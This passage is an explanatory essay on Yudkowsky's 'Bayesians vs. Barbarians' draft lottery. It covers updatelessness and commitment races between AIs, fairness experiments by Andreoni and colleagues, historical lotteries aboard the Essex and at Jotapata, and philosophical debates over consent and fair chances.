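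Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, argued in 2024 that no version of updatelessness can avoid a basic trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond better to its situation. But it may stop cooperating with the selves it would have been if things had gone differently, and others can influence it by controlling what it learns. Soto argued that an agent can't escape this trade-off by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would depend on everything it had learned. He thought that what an agent should ignore depends on its starting beliefs, so agents with different starting beliefs may make conflicting commitments. He gave less than a 50 percent chance that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

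Yudkowsky did not think this picture of an agent that is afraid to learn described updatelessness. When an updateless agent learns something, it reacts as its past self would have wanted, so the news does not set it against its other possible selves. It should need to stay ignorant only if somebody else punishes it for knowing, and Yudkowsky thought nobody should be able to profit from punishing it. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but he worried that they have to decide in advance which actions may depend on which facts, and that bad starting beliefs will make them decide badly. In the lottery, both could accept the policy "serve if selected, unless the barbarians are mild", but they would disagree about how likely capable agents are to have included the right exceptions before the first leaflet arrives.

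### When the enemy can commit too

The barbarians have so far attacked regardless, but they too could choose what to commit to. Suppose each side can stand firm or back down. The table shows invented payoffs, with the defenders' payoff first.

| | Barbarians back down | Barbarians stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders back down** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Defenders stand firm** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is also a game of Chicken. If the defenders visibly bind themselves to stand firm, the barbarians do best to back down, and the defenders get a payoff of 3. The barbarians can get the same advantage by binding themselves first. If both sides bind themselves before hearing from each other, they fight a war that neither wanted.

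Daniel Kokotajlo called this kind of contest a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He was concerned with consequentialists, by which he meant agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether somebody's earlier bad behaviour created their present options. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Each therefore wants to commit itself before the other does.

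The payoffs show how strong the temptation is. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the barbarians have already bound themselves, and the defenders do not yet know whether they have. If the defenders bind themselves now, they get 3 if the barbarians are free and 0 if they are bound. If the defenders wait, they get 1 if the barbarians are bound and, we assume, 2 if they are free, because both sides then back down. Binding is better when 3(1 − *p*) > *p* + 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is below one half. If each side thinks the other is probably still free, both bind themselves and both get 0.

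An agent loses the race to commit if it learns or works out the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commits first by the clock. It can therefore lose by thinking too carefully about its opponent. This pushes agents to commit while they know little, when they are most likely to overlook something important.

Commitments meant to prevent bullying can also cause a war. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that bind themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, then discover years later that they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

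For example, suppose they have ten units of land to share and the second AI has no use for more than five. The Nash solution gives them five each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI about 6.7 units and the second about 3.3, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If each AI insists on the definition that favours it, their demands add up to about 11.7 units, more than the ten available.

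Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem. People seldom ruin themselves this way, but he thought AIs might do so more easily because they can bind themselves by changing their code. He mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't commit herself to it.

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that appears to be committed. He used the Ultimatum game, in which two players get nothing if they cannot agree how to split $10. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player has committed to demanding $6. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for a fair share. Committing earlier doesn't help,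 because Yudkowsky responds the same way no matter when the other player committed.

The defenders can use a similar policy. If the barbarians have bound themselves to stand firm, the defenders fight with probability *f* and otherwise back down. The barbarians then get 3(1 − *f*) on average. If *f* is above one third, this is less than the 2 they would get if both sides backed down, so barbarians who foresee the policy have no reason to bind themselves.

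The policy is less attractive if the barbarians bound themselves without considering how the defenders would respond. The defenders then get about 0.67 on average by fighting a third of the time, when backing down would have given them 1. Another participant in the same discussion argued that this is the central problem, because the other side may have committed itself to being unyielding for the same reasons the defenders did, and so will not adjust to them.

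Kokotajlo agreed that properly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but he was not confident that the AIs people build will reason this way. Yudkowsky's response is not consequentialist by Kokotajlo's definition, because it sometimes rejects an offer that would leave the agent better off. Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky granted that he could not resolve a basic structural problem and said he had only described what a solution would need to look like.

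Other researchers have proposed ways to limit the damage, such as a compulsory delay during which each side announces its commitment but can still withdraw it after seeing the other's. If both sides announce that they will stand firm, the delay gives them a chance to avoid war, though they may start a new race over which of them withdraws.

Another idea is a safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that changes how a conflict plays out so that neither side is worse off than it would otherwise have been. For example, if both armies are bound to stand firm, they could settle the war by single combat, which would raise their payoffs from 0 to perhaps 0.5 each. But this also makes standing firm less dangerous, so the defenders would bind themselves whenever *p* was below two-thirds instead of one half. Both sides therefore have to keep choosing as though the worst outcome were still 0. The Center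 on Long-Term Risk, which also published the proposal for open-minded updatelessness, issued a research agenda on such agreements in April 2026.

A policy of sometimes fighting also requires a new commitment from the selected agents. When the barbarians have bound themselves, the defenders must send warriors about a third of the time into a war they could have avoided by backing down. Every agent that joins the lottery must therefore bind itself to serve even if its own side would rather not fight by the time the war starts.

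## When the agents are people

People cannot rewrite the part of themselves that makes decisions or show it to their neighbours. In *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, Yudkowsky therefore suggested what a human society under attack could do instead. He hoped first that enough people would volunteer. If they did not, the society could hold a lottery and ask the losers to fight, as they would have precommitted to do. If asking would not be enough, everyone could agree before the draw to give the losers courage-inducing drugs and to shoot any who ran away.

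### A culture of volunteers

Yudkowsky thought that people are born willing to fight for their community, so their upbringing only has to avoid spoiling this. In his view, schools should not teach children that ideal reasoners betray each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He also thought people should regard desertion as a decision to lose the war, and should know that someone who cares enough about what he is protecting can rationally fight to the death.

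Concern for others gives people as much reason to serve in a large country as in a small group. If the running example is made ten thousand times larger, a million people need 200,000 warriors, and each missing warrior adds one in 200,000 to the chance of defeat. The extra risk to each civilian is only 1.5 in a million, which a deserter can easily dismiss. But there are 800,000 civilians, so a lone deserter causes 1.2 expected deaths, as in the group of a hundred, and a person must still value a stranger's life at over 40 percent of his own before he will serve. That is a lot to expect, and relying on volunteers lets selfish people leave the danger to those who care most about others.

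One commenter agreed that a perfectly rational community could resist the barbarians, but suspected that a society becoming more rational would first get worse at fighting. All else equal, the commenter would have bet on the values and reasoning of thirteenth-century Mongolia over those of modern Harvard. Another reader found this plausible but far from obvious, because more rational societies have better science and stronger economies, and democracies can arm workers whom aristocrats would have been afraid to arm. Neither had systematic evidence, but the second reader suggested that people who start to reason a little more drop customs that work, and that they understand why those customs worked only once they reason much more.

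### Penalties and drugs

Yudkowsky defended shooting deserters on the same grounds as rewriting code: before the draw, it is the policy that gives everyone the best chance of survival. Suppose the group catches a deserter with probability *x* and shoots everyone it catches. A deserter's risk of death is then

*x* + (1 − *x*) × 0.015

A warrior who stays faces a risk of 0.5, so deserting is more dangerous if *x* is above about 0.49. If the threat works perfectly, the group never shoots anybody and each person's risk before the draw stays at 0.10. Even if one warrior in twenty panics and the group shoots everyone who does, the risk rises only to about 0.117, compared with 0.30 for surrender. A selfish person who does not yet know the result of the draw should therefore vote for the penalty.

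The threat stops working when service means certain death, because a deserter then loses nothing by running, even if the group is sure to catch him. One commenter suggested a year of torture, followed by execution, for anyone who backed out of a suicide mission. Another thought the problem seldom arose, because commanders know that troops would refuse an order to go to certain death and so do not give one. A third attributed the willingness of Japan's kamikaze pilots to a code that placed death before dishonour, an explanation closer to Yudkowsky's first substitute than to his last.

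Drugs could work where threats fail, because they act directly on fear. But a person who has just lost the draw has good reason to refuse them, so either everyone would have to take them beforehand or someone would have to force the losers to. A drug that removes fear may also impair the judgement that a warrior needs.

Penalties also need people to carry them out. Once a deserter has gone, shooting him protects the others only by deterring the remaining warriors from deserting, and his neighbours may be unwilling to do it. The group has therefore moved part of the commitment problem from the warriors to their guards, where it is easier to solve because a guard who keeps his word does not face a 50 percent chance of death.

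### Is this second-best rationality?

Alicorn, a regular contributor to LessWrong, thought Yudkowsky's proposal sounded like "second-tier" rationality. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that people get better results by following good habits and rules than by calculating the best act each time. If this applies to the lottery, serving would be another case of what Parfit called "rational irrationality".

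Yudkowsky replied that he meant something slightly different. He planned to work with self-modifying AIs, so he was interested only in decision theories that were reflectively consistent from the start, which ruled out CDT and EDT as usually formulated. If a lottery gave you the best chance of survival, provided that everyone else behaved as you did, then it was supposed to be fully rational to die when you lost. He admitted that enforcement was "second-tier-ish", a concession to people who could not meet that standard, but he still counted it as a way of maximising because people would vote for it before the lottery.

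His reply implies that the bolder of the two 2009 claims adds little in a human society, because a selfish follower of CDT would also vote for the penalties and then serve in order to avoid them. The claim matters only if some people will serve because they accept that they should do what they would have precommitted to do.

In another LessWrong discussion, one participant doubted that such a resolution would have much effect. Someone who decides to be a good person tends to notice his good deeds and overlook the rest. Likewise, someone who resolves to be reflectively consistent can choose which calculations to look at. A person who takes up exercise while feeling well may give it up on the first day he is late or depressed. The participant advised committing to particular acts, with more specific commitments for stronger temptations. A critic answered that weakness of will is common but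 not universal, and that some people might follow the calculation whenever they had it in front of them.

Good evidence supports the advice to be specific. The psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests in 2006 and found that people reach their goals more often if they plan when, where and how they will act. "If my number comes up, I will report to the barracks at six on Monday" is therefore a better resolution than "I will be consistent". But such experiments deal with goals such as exercise and study, so we cannot infer from them how well people would keep to a plan that carries a 50 percent chance of death.

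### An experiment on changing one's mind

People may depart from a fair plan even when they have nothing to gain. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) had 702 subjects in California divide lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. One of twenty tickets would win $10 for the family that held it. A computer had already divided ten, and the subject divided the other ten.

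Suppose the computer gives all its tickets to family A. A subject who wants the families to have equal chances will give all ten of hers to family B. She then learns that the winning ticket is one of hers, but not which one, and is unexpectedly allowed to divide them again. If she now gives five to each family, they have equal chances from that point on. Judged from the beginning, however, this plan gives family A a 75 percent chance: 50 percent from the computer's tickets and 25 percent from hers.

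The most common pattern was to switch from equal chances overall to an equal split of the subject's own tickets. This happened in 44.3 percent of the pairs of choices in the four main versions of the experiment, which had 239 subjects. In another 17.2 percent, the subject chose equal chances overall and kept to that choice. Subjects who had already faced both kinds of decision reversed themselves about as often as the others.

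Andreoni and colleagues considered two explanations. Subjects may care about each family's overall chance but overlook it once they hear the news. If so, those who know they do this should want to commit to their choices in advance. Or subjects may be applying a simple rule, such as "treat the families equally", to whichever tickets can still win. They would then see no inconsistency in their choices and would want to stay free to revise them.

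To find out which was right, the researchers let 72 subjects revise their choices for four rounds, then offered to let them give up later revisions. Subjects chose to commit 40.6 percent of the time and to stay free 30.2 percent of the time, and otherwise said they did not care. The demand for precommitment came mostly from people who did not need it. Subjects who had never revised chose commitment more than 65 percent of the time, perhaps to save the trouble of entering the same choice twice. Those who had switched from equal chances to an equal split at both opportunities chose commitment only 17 percent of the time and asked to stay free more than half the time.

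Another 46 subjects had to say in advance what should happen if one of their own tickets won. They split their tickets equally in 57 percent of these plans and kept the overall chances equal in 16 percent. The proportions were almost the same among subjects who revised after hearing the news, so surprise does not explain the reversals. Andreoni and colleagues concluded that most of those who switched were following a simple rule, although some seemed to want protection from their later selves.

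The rule may come from looking at only part of the problem. *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed* (Exley and Kessler, 2020) reports experiments with over 3,300 people, in which many subjects applied fairness to one component of a payment and ignored the rest, even when the components were easy to add up. Their choices depended on which component they were dividing. Someone who judges a draft lottery this way will see twenty people in danger and eighty at home, and forget that they all had the same chance of being drafted the day before.

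The ticket experiment is only weak evidence about whether a loser will serve. The subjects were giving away somebody else's $10, and they replaced one idea of fairness with another. A selected warrior has his life at stake and can desert without caring about fairness at all. Andreoni and colleagues ask whether people with a direct stake would adopt whichever idea of fairness suited them. In a 2016 experiment by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen, the players did have a stake, and some revised their choices after the result. But those players may have been making excuses for themselves or have changed their minds about what the other player would do.

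The results are more informative about the people who must enforce the draw. A jury of civilians that agreed to the lottery in good faith may later feel that fairness requires another draw, or a pardon for the deserter. They could undo the scheme without being selfish or weak-willed, and if they are like most of the subjects who switched, they will not have wanted to bind themselves against doing so.

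### Two draws in which the loser was to die

In November 1820 a sperm whale sank the American whaleship *Essex* in the Pacific, and the crew took to three small boats. By early February, four starving men were left in the captain's boat. They had already eaten the bodies of shipmates who had died, and they drew lots to decide whom to kill. The lot fell on Owen Coffin, a teenager and a cousin of the captain, George Pollard. Pollard reportedly offered to protect him, but Coffin accepted the result. Charles Ramsdell, chosen by a second draw to carry out the killing, shot him. Another ship rescued Pollard and Ramsdell later that month, after the fourth man had died.

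Josephus, a Jewish commander in the revolt against Rome, tells a different story about the fall of Jotapata in AD 67. He hid in a cave with forty others, who preferred death to capture and threatened to kill him when he proposed surrendering. He then suggested that they draw lots for the order of their deaths, with each man killed by the next. When only Josephus and one other man were left, he persuaded his companion to live, and they gave themselves up.

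Neither account is reliable. Everything we know about Coffin's draw goes back to Pollard and Ramsdell, who survived by eating him and would have wanted people to believe that the draw was fair and that he had consented. The best-known early account is by the first mate, Owen Chase, who was in another boat. The report that Pollard offered to protect Coffin comes from two missionaries who talked to Pollard in 1823. However, several people reported the draw within a few years, and their accounts agree on the main points.

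Josephus is our only source for Jotapata. He wrote in Rome under the patronage of the family that had defeated him, and he had to explain how he had survived. In a fair draw, he would have had a 2 in 41 chance, or about 5 percent, of being among the last two. He attributes his survival to luck or divine providence. A medieval Slavonic version of his book adds that he cheated in the counting.

If we take both stories at face value, the difference in behaviour is easy to understand. The *Essex* draw gave each man a three-in-four chance of escaping the lot, and without a draw all four would probably have starved. The draw at Jotapata decided only the order in which everyone would die, so a man who wanted to live gained only time from it. Josephus resembles an agent that joins the scheme intending to desert. He could desert because the number of people able to enforce the agreement fell with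 each death, from forty to one. Coffin faced three men who needed him dead, though he declined a way out if Pollard's offer was genuine.

### Liberty and consent

Yudkowsky's case for penalties depends on people agreeing to them before the draw. The AIs in his example can make the lottery conditional on unanimous consent, but in a country of millions somebody will always refuse. A pacifist may think it wrong to fight at all, and another person may mind living under the barbarians much less than their neighbours do. If the majority drafts them anyway, it cannot justify punishing them by saying they agreed to it.

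One reply is that they benefit from the defence and so owe their share of the work. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a similar principle in 1955, that people who accept restrictions in a joint undertaking have a right to the same restraint from others who have benefited from it. Robert Nozick answered in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a story about neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. You have enjoyed listening from your window but never asked for it, and Nozick denied that you must give up a day when your turn comes. Defence matters far more than entertainment, which strengthens Hart's side. But people who did not ask for defence also cannot decline it, because an army that protects the city protects everyone inside.

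People born after the agreement have not consented even by voting. The group could ask each generation for its consent before its first draw. But a young person who can refuse without penalty will do better by refusing, as any free-rider does. If the group penalizes refusal, the consent it gets is hardly free.

A defender can say that the young *would* have agreed to the lottery, since it lowers their risk from 0.30 to 0.10. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to such arguments that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. It can at most point to a good reason for the arrangement, which then has to stand without any appeal to consent. Here the reason is the lower risk, a serious consideration but a weaker one for somebody who values liberty above safety.

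### Rulers who misuse the scheme

Yudkowsky criticised drafts as states practise them, calling them "a tool of kings playing games in need of toy soldiers". He thought Americans were right to flee to Canada to avoid fighting in Vietnam. He also did not condemn the soldiers in Vietnam who killed their own officers, since they could consistently have preferred that nobody take part in the draft. His own lottery is only for people who already agree that fighting is better than surrender.

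A ruler can imitate this by exaggerating the danger. Suppose the risk of death is 0.02 under surrender and 0.10 under the lottery. A ruler who wants a war need only persuade people that the risk under surrender is 0.30. He may also have exempted himself and his children from the draw, in which case he gains from the war without sharing its risks.

Even in hindsight, people disagree about which wars were worth fighting. One commenter claimed that hardly any American war had served Americans' self-interest. Another replied that the country had done well out of its wars with Mexico and Spain. The first commenter agreed but said those wars were not worth risking one's own life for, and admitted judging some wars by the national interest and others by personal interest. A ruler can deliberately make the same switch by asking citizens to risk their lives for gains that will go to the state.

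A group could require a vote before each war and include its leaders in the draw. These safeguards help, but once a government has the means to drug its soldiers and shoot deserters, it can do so in wars the citizens would never have chosen. Rewritten AIs can limit their commitment to one war in their code, whereas citizens have to rely on the people with the guns to respect that limit.

### Does an equal chance make the result fair?

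Even if the lottery is honest, the war is necessary and everyone has consented, twenty people end up in danger while eighty stay at home. The expected number of deaths would be the same if the group named the twenty without a draw.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a similar case to criticise John Harsanyi, who held that society should maximise the sum of people's expected utilities. In one arrangement, A gets a unit of utility for certain and B gets nothing. In the other, a coin toss decides which of them gets it. Expected utilities sum to 1 in both, so the two are equally good by Harsanyi's rule. Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives B a fair chance.

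But if a toss is better than giving the unit straight to A, it seems that B can ask for another toss whenever A wins. The economist Mark Machina answered this with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She tosses a coin and Abby wins. Ben says she ought to toss again, since she prefers a toss to giving the treat straight to Abby. She tells him that he has had his chance. Her preference is consistent because she counts the risk that Ben has already taken. The civilians can give the same answer to a warrior who wants a second draw.

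In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome argued that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have equal claims to something only some can have, a lottery gives each a chance of getting it, which he counted as a kind of substitute satisfaction. A fair draw therefore makes the result less unfair, but not completely fair, because the losers' claims to safety were as strong as the winners'. This supports giving warriors honours and pensions afterwards. Broome also discussed a mission that will probably kill whoever goes, where one candidate would do the job better than the rest. Her talent does not weaken her claim to stay at home, so fairness may favour a draw even though sending her would bring better results.

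A lottery that gives everyone equal chances and lowers everyone's risk may still be unacceptable. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris imagined a society that gives everyone a number. When two patients are dying for lack of organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save both. If each member of the society would otherwise have a 2 percent chance of dying for lack of an organ, the scheme replaces this with about a 1 percent chance of being killed as a donor. It passes the same test as the warriors' lottery, yet most people find it appalling. Harris challenged them to say what was wrong with it.

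Peter Singer replied in 1977 that the scheme would weaken people's reasons to look after their health, since the careful would die to save the reckless, and so might not save lives in the long run. That objection has little force against the warriors' lottery, because the barbarians attack whether or not people have been careful. A more common reply is that the doctors kill an innocent person and use his body, while the army only sends a warrior into danger and hopes that he will come back. When *d* = 1 the army has no such hope, although the enemy still kills him. But if he runs and his own side shoots him, as everyone agreed before the draw, then the army kills him itself, as the doctors kill their patient.
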